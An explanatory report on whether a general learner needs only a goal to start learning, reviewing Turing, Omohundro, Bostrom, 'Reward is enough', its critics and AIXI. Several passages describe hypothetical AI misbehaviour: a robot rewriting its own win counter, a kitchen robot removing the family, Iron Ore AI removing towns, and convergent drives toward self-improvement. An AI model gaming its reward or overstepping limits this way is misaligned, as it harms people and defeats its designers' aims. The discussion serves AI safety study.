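# Whether a general learner needs only an initial goal to start learning autonomously

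## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence researchers have long hoped to build a general learner, a system whose learning method does not depend on the subject and which can in principle acquire knowledge in any domain. Some of them hold that, given almost any goal and a rich enough world, such a system will acquire knowledge and skills by itself. Others reply that a system given only a goal would not start learning, or would learn the wrong things. The dispute bears on how much a designer has to build in before a machine can learn unaided, and on whether what it learns will be useful to the person who set the goal.

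Suppose a programmer writes a function f and states the goal of making f(x) as large as possible. The goal specifies which values of x are better, but a program that contains nothing else never produces an x. The programmer has to add a search method, even a crude one such as trying numbers at random and keeping the best.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) used the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can count upwards from 51 or draw numbers at random. The only answer is 81, so counting finds it on the 31st try, while random drawing with repeats allowed takes 149 tries on average. The goal is the same in both cases, but the method affects how long the search takes. Turing nevertheless preferred the random method for learning, which he described as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher.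 He expected many behaviours to do so, but an orderly search might first have to go through a very large range that contains none of them.

### Early statements of the aim

Turing came to learning machines by estimating the labour needed to program a computer that could pass for a person in typed conversation. He guessed that the computer would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate for fifty years could finish the job if they discarded none of their work.

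Turing's alternative was to imitate how an adult mind develops. He divided that process into the mind's initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. A programmer could then write only the child's mind and leave the rest to teaching. Turing compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the mechanism would be small enough to program easily. He did not expect the first attempt to succeed, so the experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again, much as evolution does but with judgment in place of natural selection. The plan therefore requires far more than a goal, because somebody has to find the child program by trial and somebody has to teach it.

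Turing also considered teaching by reward and punishment alone. He built a machine in which a punishment made the events just before it less likely to recur and a reward made them more likely. He taught it a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to count it a success. He concluded that rewards and punishments "can at best be a part of the teaching process". If the teacher has no other channel, the information that reaches the pupil roughly "does not exceed the total number of rewards and punishments applied". A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows. Turing therefore proposed adding an "unemotional" channel. The teacher would use rewards to teach the machine to obey orders in a symbolic language, then do most of the teaching in that language. Turing's limit is rough, and later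 theorists have quantified it, but it already distinguishes having a goal from having enough information to reach it.

One of Turing's comparisons comes close to this question. An idea put into a machine might die away, like the note of a piano string after the hammer strikes. Or it might set off activity that keeps growing, as a single neutron from outside does in an atomic pile above the critical size. In a smaller pile, the disturbance from the same neutron dies away. Turing asked whether anyone could make a machine "super-critical" and left the question open.

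Half a century later, Peter Voss, who was then building a prototype, defined general intelligence in *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002) as the ability to learn anything in principle. He required the learning to be autonomous, goal-directed and adaptive. Autonomous learning uses both exposure to data and the system's own experiments. Goal-directed learning serves goals that may be hard-wired, set from outside or generated by the system, and it is selective because the world offers far more detail than any system can process. Adaptive learning accumulates, and adjusts when goals or surroundings change. Voss did not think a goal would be enough to start such learning. His design also called for senses, a coherent store of knowledge, adjustable means of acting, control over which data to take in, and "some feedback mechanism". He also thought generality could weaken performance on a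 single task, remarking that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would not have become champion if its designers had also built it to learn language and direct air traffic.

The hope has serious backing today. Fortune (2026) reported in January that David Silver, a leading advocate of learning from experience, was leaving Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, which Huang and Lin wrote for Sequoia, an investor in the company, says that Silver's planned "superlearner" will discover all knowledge through its own experience, without imitating people or training on existing data. This is an investor's account of an ambition, but even so it places the learner in "a world built to teach it", which a designer would have to build.

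### The loop of learner and world

Testing such ambitions requires a description of learning that makes every ingredient explicit. The usual description comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and error. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, describes learning as a loop. At each time step, the learner receives an observation of the world and selects an action. One step later, the world returns a new observation and a number, the reward. Anything the learner cannot change at will counts as part of the world, so the world includes the calculation of the reward and, usually, a robot's own motors.

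A learner's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed so far. The textbook version assumes that each observation, called a state, includes everything about the past that matters for the future. Real learners seldom get that much from one observation, so they have to rely on memory.

The learner's task is to choose actions that make the expected return as large as possible. The return from time t is

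Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where each R is a reward and γ, the discount rate, is a number from 0 to 1. When γ is below 1 and the rewards have an upper and a lower limit, the sum is finite: a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. The discount rate also fixes how much patience the goal rewards. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and time spent finding things out can never pay for itself later. At γ = 0.9 a reward that arrives a hundred steps from now has about 0.00003 of the weight of one that arrives at the next step. Two learners with the same rewards and different discount rates therefore have different goals, and long study may be worthwhile for only one of them.

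This is why exploration, acting in order to find something out, is a problem in its own right. Without exploring, a learner keeps to the best action it has tried so far, which may be a poor one. But exploring can mean giving up immediate reward, and a learner that does nothing else never uses what it has found.

A goal here is any specification of which outcomes count as better. It can be a reward, a utility function (a rule that assigns a value to each outcome) or an instruction in words. Sutton and Barto proposed the "reward hypothesis", that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. This hypothesis is about how to express goals, and it does not imply that a system with such a goal will learn anything. The bolder hypothesis that reward is enough to produce intelligence does concern learning.

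They also say that a reward should convey what the designer wants done, not how to do it. In their example, a chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for capturing pieces, because it might otherwise find ways to capture pieces and still lose the game. The designer can instead put knowledge of how to play into the learner's initial policy or its initial estimates of how much return follows from each situation. The textbook thus already allows a learner to start with knowledge that is not part of its goal.

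### What "only a goal" leaves out

The phrase leaves out the learning method, the prior, the world, the feedback, the computing power and the time. The word "seed" covers what the designer puts into the learner before it starts, including goals, learning method and initial knowledge. Writers on AI risk use the word more narrowly. On the community site LessWrong, "seed AI", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term, means a system that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code. A seed in the broad sense doesn't need that ability.

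The f(x) program lacks a learning method, which is a procedure that changes the policy in response to experience. The prior, which is easier to overlook, is the set of assumptions the learner holds, before any experience, about which worlds are likely. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, point out that no animal begins life with a randomly connected nervous system. Infants start with blurred vision and with muscles that move together in groups, and both restrictions greatly shrink the search. A robot or animated body can move in roughly 200 to 300 independent ways, and even 200 with only two settings each would give about 10⁶⁰ combinations to try.

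Dupoux and colleagues also describe a problem with how learning could begin. They divide a learner into a part that learns by observing, a part that learns by acting, and a controller that switches between them. The observing part needs data that only action can generate, while the acting part needs perceptions already organised well enough to guide action. The controller relies on signals of error and uncertainty that the other two cannot yet supply reliably. They propose solving this with two nested loops. In the inner loop, a learner lives one life under a fixed controller. In the outer loop, a process like evolution adjusts the starting state of all three parts according to how well learners do over their whole lives.

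In that scheme people would write by hand only the measure of success and the environments, which seems very close to needing only a goal and a world. It would take a lot of time and computing power, because a whole life gives the outer loop only one data point. Dupoux and colleagues therefore expect to need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of data points. They concede that using evolution to explain how an infant can begin to learn partly shifts the question to how evolution produced a creature that could.

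AERA, an architecture from Reykjavik, is meant to grow its own knowledge from a small seed of initial code. OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA* states that no system can build itself completely from scratch and that AERA is "born" with some innate knowledge. *Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning* (Thórisson, 2020), by one of AERA's developers, attaches two conditions to the hypothesis that such a system could learn about any phenomenon. The seed must refer to variables that the system can observe from birth, and each new phenomenon must share at least one observable or inferred feature with what the system already knows. The second condition limits the world as well as the seed, because the system cannot start learning about something wholly unlike what it knows.

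A learner needs feedback it can use to improve. In the slides for *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto require that the learner be able to measure success explicitly and often. An exercise in their textbook describes a robot in a maze that receives a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The robot doesn't improve, no matter how long it runs. Every escape earns the same total reward, however many steps it takes, so the reward contains no information about speed. A reward of −1 for each step in the maze would provide that information.

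Computing power matters even when there is nothing left to discover about the world. The same textbook notes that a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

### Three claims to keep apart

The claim that a general learner needs only a goal can mean three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The motive claim is that almost any goal gives a capable planner a reason to acquire knowledge, in the sense that acquiring it raises the planner's expected return. The claim takes the planner as given and concerns only whether the goal makes knowledge worth acquiring. An argument or proof that covers a wide range of goals would support it, as would evidence that systems with unrelated goals all gather information before they act. Goals for which knowledge does not raise expected return count against it. Some are easy to construct, such as maximising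 a function that has the same value everywhere, or any goal with a discount rate of zero. How much they weaken the claim depends on whether they are rare or include many of the goals that people would actually set.

The sufficiency claim is much stronger: given a general learner and a rich world, a designer needs to supply only a goal. An experimenter could support it by testing the same learner in many settings, changing only the world and the reward, and finding that it learns a broad range of skills each time. The strongest evidence against it would be that learning stops when an experimenter keeps the goal fixed but removes something else, such as prior knowledge or frequent feedback.

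This claim is easy to make true by definition. If "general learner" just means a system that learns from any goal, no experiment could refute the claim. If a world counts as rich only after its designer has arranged it as a course of lessons, the designer has supplied much more than a goal. A fair test therefore defines the learner and the world in advance and counts the work that went into designing each. It also sets a time limit, because a method that would take a billion years to succeed can learn in principle but has no practical use.

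According to the usefulness claim, the knowledge gained in this way will be broad and will serve whoever set the goal. Performance on tasks that the training reward never covered shows how broad the knowledge is. Whether it serves the person who set the goal is harder to measure, because the reward is often a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. A high score on the proxy doesn't show that the designer got what they wanted, so the person who set the goal has to judge the result. Sutton and Barto imagine a chess program that captures many pieces but loses its games. It would have learned autonomously from the goal it had, but it would still be evidence against the usefulness claim.

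## Arguments that any goal gives a reason to learn

The best-known argument for the motive claim comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would try to understand and improve itself, regardless of its goal or the techniques used to build it. He illustrated the reasoning with a chess-playing robot in a talk the same year, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

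### From a goal to self-study

The argument begins with a system that predicts the results of its possible actions and takes the one it expects to serve its goal best. Some of these actions change the system's own software or hardware. Most actions help once, but a faster algorithm or a better way of learning helps with every later decision. A chess robot that found a way to learn openings twice as fast would benefit in every game it played afterwards. The system's goal therefore gives it a strong reason to look for such changes.

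Because these changes last, mistakes in making them are also serious. A change that accidentally altered the system's goal would turn all its later behaviour away from its current goal. Omohundro imagined a book-loving system that somehow acquires the goal of burning books. To avoid such accidents, a system has a reason to learn in detail how it works before changing itself. If it has no good model of itself, Omohundro expected it to build one through "learning and study".

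Omohundro also made an argument for learning that he borrowed from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis can keep travelling in circles, losing time and money without ending up better off by their own standards. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent avoids such losses only if it behaves as though it were maximising expected utility. It must also learn from new evidence by revising its probabilities with Bayes' rule. Business rivals and competing species put pressure only on the weaknesses they can currently exploit. Omohundro thought that a system able to inspect its own design would look for all its weaknesses, as long as the search did not take too many resources.

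Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The argument assumes that a system can already predict the effects of its actions, compare them and modify itself. It therefore supports the claim that any goal gives a reason to learn, but it does not explain how a system without those abilities would acquire them.

What the system has reason to learn also depends on exactly what the goal refers to. If the robot's goal is to make the number in its internal register of wins as large as possible, it can change the number directly, which requires knowledge of its own memory but not of chess.

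In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib questions whether having a goal gives an AI system a reason to improve itself. Nobody has a reliable way to make a more capable AI system share its maker's goals. Salib argues that an AI system would face this problem just as people do, because by making a system more capable than itself, it might create a powerful competitor. Omohundro had treated an accidental change of goals as a reason to be careful, while Salib treats it as an incentive not to self-improve. The objection does not apply to most learning, since a chess robot can study openings without building a more capable successor. It may even add a reason to learn, because a system that could not yet improve itself safely would gain from finding out how.

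### When knowledge is worth its cost

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave a more guarded version of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he defended two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, so even a brilliant agent could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims raise the chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom included better reasoning among these aims because it leads to better decisions, and he expected agents to value many kinds of information for the same reason. For example, an agent that counts sand and one that makes paperclips might both study engineering.

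Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. On this account, an agent with no curiosity may still have reasons to learn.

Decision theory makes this precise by defining the value of a piece of information as the expected result of the best decision made with it, minus the expected result of the best decision made without it. Suppose a $10 prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. An agent can expect $5 if it has to guess and $10 if it knows where the prize is, so the information is worth $5. The same information is worth nothing to an agent that would receive $10 from either door. In the standard model the value is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned. But getting the information can still leave the agent worse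 off. If looking behind a door costs $6, for example, the agent does better to guess. The value is much harder to calculate for a learner that makes many decisions in a row in a world it does not yet know.

Bostrom listed several such limits. Knowledge takes time, effort and storage, an agent with reliable expert advice may need little of its own, and some agents may have goals that include not knowing certain things. His example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. He also saw less reason than Omohundro did for agents to make their beliefs consistent. An agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers, or that refuses all bets, loses little by leaving some inconsistencies alone and saves the effort of removing them.

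Some goals that look small can still give an agent a reason to keep finding things out. Bostrom considered an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep checking its count. Each check makes success slightly more certain, so an agent that maximises expected utility will go on checking until another action has a higher expected utility. It would gather information for a very long time, but it might learn only about those paperclips. According to Bostrom, an agent has the strongest reason to improve its own intelligence when its goal is fairly unbounded and it has a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

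The motive claim therefore holds for many goals but not for every goal in every situation. An agent has a reason to acquire knowledge when the knowledge could change its decisions and the improvement would outweigh the downsides of acquiring it. This also matters for the usefulness claim, because an agent that learns only what affects its own decisions has no reason to acquire broad knowledge unless its goal and its world make that knowledge worth acquiring.

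### The agent that waits for continental drift

Some sceptics argue that intelligence is only a potential, and that an agent will use no more of it than its goal requires. For example, an artificial agent told to reach Africa, but not how or when, might wait for continental drift to carry it there. People would find this absurd because they care about time, but the agent's goal doesn't include speed, effort or efficiency. The sceptics conclude that a designer has to specify these too. They add that a human infant without hunger, pain or any wish for status would not grow up to seek wealth or power, however intelligent it was.

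Defenders of the motive claim reply that any risk of destruction favours acting sooner. Suppose reaching Africa is worth 100 units of utility and the agent has a 0.00001% chance of destruction each year. Waiting one year then lowers its expected utility by about 0.00001 units. That favours leaving now if everything else is equal, though even a small benefit from delay would outweigh it. But if the drift took 50 million years, the agent would have less than a 1% chance of surviving the wait, and the expected value of its plan would fall from 100 to about 0.7.

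Patience may even give an agent more reason to learn. An agent that cared about the distant future as much as the present might begin by making sure that both it and Africa would survive. It could then study meteorites and how to deflect them, although neither was part of its goal.

These replies assume an agent that maximises expected utility, which the sceptics regard as one sophisticated design among many, not an automatic result of intelligence. A system that accepts the first plan it judges good enough might well stay where it is. Their example shows that an instruction such as "reach Africa" may not rank an early arrival above a late one, though a discount rate below 1 would. Idle agents are unlikely in practice, because programmers usually want results soon and few would deliberately write a program that behaves exactly like one that does nothing. But the reason to hurry then comes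 partly from the designer's other preferences, not from the instruction alone.

Defenders also point out that programmers give a chess program the goal of checkmate but do not tell it how to win a particular game. The program selects moves that lead to checkmate. This example shows that a program with a goal can make choices that its programmers did not make for it, but it shows less about learning. The programmers also supplied the rules and a search method, and a program that analyses every position from scratch can play a thousand games without improving.

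Another reply is that an agent with a goal but no strategy is an incomplete description, like the f(x) program. This objection applies to the sufficiency claim but not to the motive claim, because a capable planner already has a strategy. It also suggests a better question: which initial strategies lead to general intelligence in reasonably favourable conditions? The answer depends on how much help the conditions may include. An agent whose only strategy was to find the nearest disk and replace its own program with the disk's contents would become generally intelligent if the disk happened to hold a generally intelligent program. Most people would call that copying, but people also learn a great deal from one another, and the line between copying and learning with help is hard to draw exactly.

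### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all then at DeepMind, made the broader claim that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward for an agent acting in its environment. Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is about how goals can be expressed, whereas this claim is about the abilities that arise from pursuing any goal.

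Silver and colleagues' main example is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To stay fed, it has to recognise good nuts, understand them, handle them, choose where to hide them and remember the hiding places. It may even need to mislead other squirrels about where they are. Perception, knowledge, movement, planning, memory and social skill would all serve one goal. Silver and colleagues claimed that abilities nobody rewarded directly would arise because they help the agent to obtain some other reward. This is a much stronger claim than that a designer can always obtain a particular ability by rewarding it directly, for instance by rewarding a learner for every object it names correctly.

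They also explained why such an agent would have to learn. An early human might have been born in the Arctic or in Africa, and might have faced polar bears or lions, built with ice or mud, hunted or farmed, or gone blind or deaf. No agent can store all the detailed knowledge that every possible life would require, so it has to learn what its own life requires. This supports the motive claim without relying on self-modification, because even a perfectly informed designer could not put all that knowledge into the agent at the start.

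Silver and colleagues suggested that the emergence of intelligence "may be quite robust to the nature of the reward signal". A squirrel would still have to see, move and handle things whether it maximised its survival time or its number of offspring. In another of their examples, an agent receives a reward of 1 each time it collects a round pebble. To collect as many as possible, it might learn to classify pebbles, find beaches, understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, develop new technology or found a pebble-collecting company.

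The robustness claim rests on examples like these, not on a test that varies only the reward. In the examples, the agent can usually keep increasing its total reward, and its surroundings contain many obstacles and opportunities. If the pebble reward stopped after the first pebble, a short walk along a beach would earn all of it. The claim is plausible for open-ended rewards in complicated worlds, but not all goals fit that description.

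"Reward is Enough" followed this hypothesis about how to understand intelligence with a conjecture about how to build it. It proposed that powerful reinforcement learning agents in complex environments would in practice develop sophisticated intelligence. It argued that an agent that can keep adjusting its behaviour to obtain more reward must eventually produce any ability that its environment repeatedly demands. The paper cited as evidence AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself, and agents that learned Atari games or robotic grasping. It acknowledged that all of these worked in far narrower settings than an animal does.

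The conjecture depends on having a learner that can keep improving, but "Reward is Enough" leaves open how to build an agent that maximises reward well, and allows that it might need algorithms nobody has discovered yet. The paper gives no guarantee of sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. How fast abilities emerge, and how far they develop, would depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and the learner's built-in assumptions. The paper also acknowledges that one can construct artificial worlds in which learning fails.

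An agent also needs some knowledge from the start. A newborn gazelle may need to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. Silver and colleagues accepted that evolution or a designer has to provide what an agent needs before it has any experience. They also wrote that learning from long or endless streams of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback. Given these concessions, "enough" means that reward is enough as an objective, not that a designer can leave out everything else. The paper supports the sufficiency claim only as a conjecture about learners that nobody has built yet.

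They did answer Turing's worry that rewards alone carry too little information, replying that an effective agent can also learn from everything else it observes. It can find out which observations usually come before a reward, predict what it will see next, or watch how other agents behave. This is a good answer, since the reward no longer has to carry all the information. But the learning method now has to extract the rest from observations, and reward by itself does not supply that method.

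### Objections to "enough"

Herbert Roitblat called the hypothesis circular in *Building artificial intelligence*, an essay for TechTalks. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as an ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence as the result of maximising reward. Roitblat compared this to the character in a Molière play who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The charge is fair as far as the definition goes, because if intelligence just means success in obtaining reward, successful reward-seekers are intelligent by definition. But it isn't true by definition that hunger will lead a learner to develop a memory for hidden nuts. An experimenter could build a world in which such a memory would help the learner get more food, and find that the learner never developed one.

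Roitblat's other main objection is that reward selects among actions but cannot create them. A mouse in a cave will not learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat, however useful that would be. Behaviourist psychologists trained pigeons to peck a lighted key for food, and found out only much later that pigeons peck a lighted key in a dark box even without a reward. The experimenters had happened to choose something the birds already tended to do. Roitblat argued that AlphaZero's designers had similarly solved much of the problem for it by giving it the rules, a method for searching possible moves, and a network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move. AlphaZero never had to discover that it was playing a game or that players take turns, and its only possible actions were moves in the game.

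This counts heavily against a strict reading of the sufficiency claim, but less against the 2021 paper, in which Silver and colleagues explicitly allow for innate knowledge. Selection can also produce new behaviour when simple actions combine. A learner that can only press the keys of a keyboard can type any possible text, even though its designer wrote none of them. The enormous number of combinations limits it, so the problem becomes one of sample efficiency, which Silver and colleagues did not guarantee.

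Vacslav Glukhov, an AI researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, drew a similar distinction between optimisation and invention in *Reward is not enough* (2022). His example was sending messages over an unreliable channel. The simplest protection is to send N copies. The chance of an error then falls roughly as f to the power N, where f is a number below 1, while the amount of data sent rises in proportion to N. Optimisation can find the value of N that best balances the two. Engineers have a far more efficient method, the block code, which adds a short summary to each block of data so that the receiver can repair damage. Glukhov argued that no agent trained to maximise a single reward could reinvent the block code.

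Adjusting N will never produce a block code, because N is the only thing the search can change. A learner that could write and test whole coding programs would have block codes among its options, even with the same reward for efficient, accurate transmission. The example therefore shows how much depends on the range of designs a learner can try, but not that a single reward makes invention impossible.

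In *Scalar reward is not enough*, their reply to Silver and colleagues, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) disputed the assumption that one number can represent everything an agent cares about. They objected that many tasks involve several conflicting goals, and that adding the goals together with fixed weights rules out some of the best compromises. But they agreed that an agent can develop knowledge, learning and imitation by maximising a single number, which is the point that matters most for the motive claim.

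Suppose, for example, that a designer cares about speed and safety, and a learner can follow one of three policies, which score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 4 and 4 on the two measures. A designer who wants a reasonable amount of both would choose the third. Let the reward be w × speed + (1 − w) × safety, where w is any weight from 0 to 1. The third policy always earns 4, while the better of the other two always earns at least 5, so no weight will make the learner choose the third.

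A designer who knew which compromise was right could avoid this by using a different formula, such as rewarding the lower of the two scores at the end of the task. But Vamplew and colleagues argued that, even with a better formula, a learner that has only received the combined number has no basis for adapting when the priorities change. One that receives separate scores can keep learning about safety while its current goal is mostly speed, and can switch almost at once. Silver and colleagues had argued that the single-reward problem is the general one, so a solution to it would cover the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues replied that the single-reward problem is itself a special case, since a single number is a list of scores with one entry. For the usefulness claim, the difficulty of adapting to new priorities suggests that a learner may acquire a lot of knowledge from one reward and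 still be slow to use it for a new purpose.

The pebble collector worried the critics more than it impressed them. Vamplew and colleagues noted that it closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent system that enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. The pebble reward includes no stopping point and no penalty for damage. In a short restatement of their reply, Vamplew and colleagues (2023) argued that even if a single reward is enough to produce general intelligence, it is not enough to make that intelligence share human aims.

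Glukhov made the same kind of objection to another of Silver and colleagues' examples, a kitchen robot whose only reward is cleanliness. They expected it to learn about utensils, remember where they belong and encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov pointed out that it could also keep the kitchen permanently clean by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the family. A robot cannot safely learn by trial and error that it must not kill, so somebody has to supply that rule in advance. Silver and colleagues had suggested that people could provide the reward themselves, which would allow fuzzy goals such as "I'll know it when I see it". Glukhov replied that a human evaluator would then have to be present throughout the trial and error, and that examples of good behaviour would speed up learning but also put human intelligence into the process.

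The stories of the pebble collector and the murderous kitchen robot both rely on the assumption that a simple goal gives a capable agent reasons to learn a great deal about the world, so neither is evidence against the motive claim. They do count against the usefulness claim, because knowledge that helps the agent earn reward may not be useful to the designer.

### Narrow goals in closed and open worlds

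A different objection is that some goals are too narrow ever to start general learning. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg begin from the philosophical view that action requires both beliefs and desires. Improving an agent's beliefs does not by itself give it a desire to act on. They treat a desire as a disposition to do whatever the agent believes will bring something about, so a machine can have one without feeling anything.

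They call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because, together with the belief that there is salad nearby, it yields a new desire to eat the salad. AlphaZero's desire is to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. It can derive from this a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not a desire to find more opponents. If it had the broader desire to win chess matches and suitable beliefs about the world, it would try to persuade people to play.

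Jebari and Lundborg base their argument on a difference in how agents acquire beliefs and desires. Someone who believes that it is raining can check by looking out of the window, but looking cannot show them that they ought to want rain. They will come to want it only if it serves something they already want, or if an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection, gives them the desire. Jebari and Lundborg conclude that an agent cannot derive a more productive desire from a less productive one, so a system whose desires concern only a chessboard will remain a chess specialist, no matter how well it plays.

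*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, had made a similar criticism of Omohundro. Designers define a chess program's goal within a particular search space, the possible moves in a game of chess. Stealing computers and threatening opponents are not chess moves, so they fall outside that space. The post conceded that enlarging the space would change this, and that anyone who taught chess to an armed military drone should not be surprised if it killed its opponent.

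Evolution looks like a counterexample, since very simple organisms gave rise to animals that can act in many situations. Jebari and Lundborg reply that selection pressure came from outside the organisms and acted as a kind of programmer. This reply preserves their conclusion about what a narrow system can do by itself, but it doesn't rule out the kind of outer loop that Dupoux and colleagues propose, in which designers supply the selection. Jebari and Lundborg do, however, regard artificial evolution as slow and inefficient without close human guidance.

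They also consider machines that act in the physical world. An automatic lawn mower might find that sticks obstruct it and conclude that it should remove the tree they fall from. Jebari and Lundborg answer that real machines usually have much more specific instructions than people imagine. A robot vacuum cleaner may look as though it is trying to clean the room when it is only following a rule to turn at a random angle after each bump. In this report's terms, its designers gave it a policy rather than a goal.

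The pebble collector is a harder case for Jebari and Lundborg, because its reward seems as narrow as AlphaZero's but is highly productive by their definition. The reward concerns a single kind of object, yet collecting pebbles can call for action on beaches, in workshops and in meetings. They would probably accept that it is productive, as they say the same about the desire to make as many paperclips as possible. They also imagine a system, Iron Ore AI, that starts with little intelligence and the goal of producing pig iron from iron ore, and later plans to remove towns that stand on ore deposits.

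The pebble collector and AlphaZero differ mainly in the worlds they act in. AlphaZero observes board positions and makes legal moves, so no knowledge of tides or people could increase its reward. On a small grid where the only actions are steps in four directions, the pebble reward would give a learner reason to learn some routes and nothing else. A chess robot free to talk, travel and buy hardware could win more games by studying its opponents, even if its reward were still 1 for every win. A goal's productivity therefore depends partly on which observations and actions the designer has connected to it. Jebari and Lundborg are right that further practice would not turn AlphaZero, as built, into a general learner, but the same conclusion does not follow for every goal with a narrow subject.

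Even in an open world, the learning may not happen. Jebari and Lundborg discuss a computer game, described by the physicist Max Tegmark, in which a program scores points by saving sheep and loses its character if a wolf catches it. Tegmark took the program to have acquired a goal of self-preservation. Jebari and Lundborg reply that it had merely learned a sequence of moves that scores well in the game's maze, and would not avoid a different predator. A pebble collector could likewise end up with a routine that works on one beach and no understanding of tides or tools. It would have a reason to learn, because more knowledge would bring it more pebbles, but whether it did would depend on how it explores and learns from what it finds.

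## Mathematical results on an ideal learner

One way to study whether a goal is enough is to consider a learner with unlimited computing power and memory. The standard model of such a learner is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with no specific knowledge of its surroundings. It treats every world that a computer program could simulate as possible, and at each step it takes the action with the highest expected reward. If a reward were not enough to make AIXI learn what it needed, more computing power would not help.

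### The AIXI formula

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a simple version of the rule for choosing the action a at step k:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here o is an observation, r is a reward and m is the last step of the agent's life. Each q is a program that simulates a possible world, taking the agent's actions as input and producing observations and rewards as output. The final sum includes only programs that reproduce the whole sequence of observations and rewards, including those the agent has already seen, so AIXI learns by dropping the programs that its experience contradicts.

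AIXI's prior gives each program q a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program about a millionth. This prior comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. It favours simple explanations without ruling out any that fit the evidence.

The square bracket contains the total reward from now until step m. Sums and maxima alternate to its left. Each Σ averages over what the world might return next, and each max represents the agent then choosing the best action given what it will have seen by then. The arg max at the front selects the current action with the highest average total reward.

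The goal enters this formula only through r. AIXI's designer would also have supplied a planning method, a prior and a rule for revising the prior. Hutter did not expect even these to be enough in practice. A robot controlled by AIXI would be "born" knowing essentially nothing about our world, and without a teacher to guide it at first, it "would simply run out of battery".

### When exploring pays

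AIXI may explore even though no term in its formula rewards curiosity. The formula maximizes over each later action given the observations before it, so an action that reveals something useful raises the value of later decisions. This extends the value of information from one decision to a lifetime of them. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its world.

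Suppose a known option gives a reward of 0.5 at every step forever. With probability p, an unknown option gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and otherwise it always gives 0. The discount rate is 0.99, so a steady reward of 1 is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 and the known option is worth 50.

If the agent can go back after a failed trial, it receives 0 for one step and then returns to the known option, which is worth 0.99 × 50 = 49.5 measured at the time of the trial. Trying the unknown option is therefore worth 100p + 49.5(1 − p), which exceeds 50 when p is above 0.5/50.5, or about 1%. If the agent cannot go back, trying is worth 100p, so p has to exceed 50%.

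An agent that gives the unknown option a 10% chance would therefore try it in the first world, where the trial is worth 54.55, and refuse in the second, where it is worth 10. The reward and the discount rate are the same in both. An agent in the first world that gives the option only a 0.5% chance would also refuse. Lowering the discount rate from 0.99 to 0.9, which makes the agent less patient, raises the threshold in the first world from about 1% to about 9%. Whether the same kind of reward leads to learning depends on the agent's prior, its patience and whether its world lets it undo a mistake.

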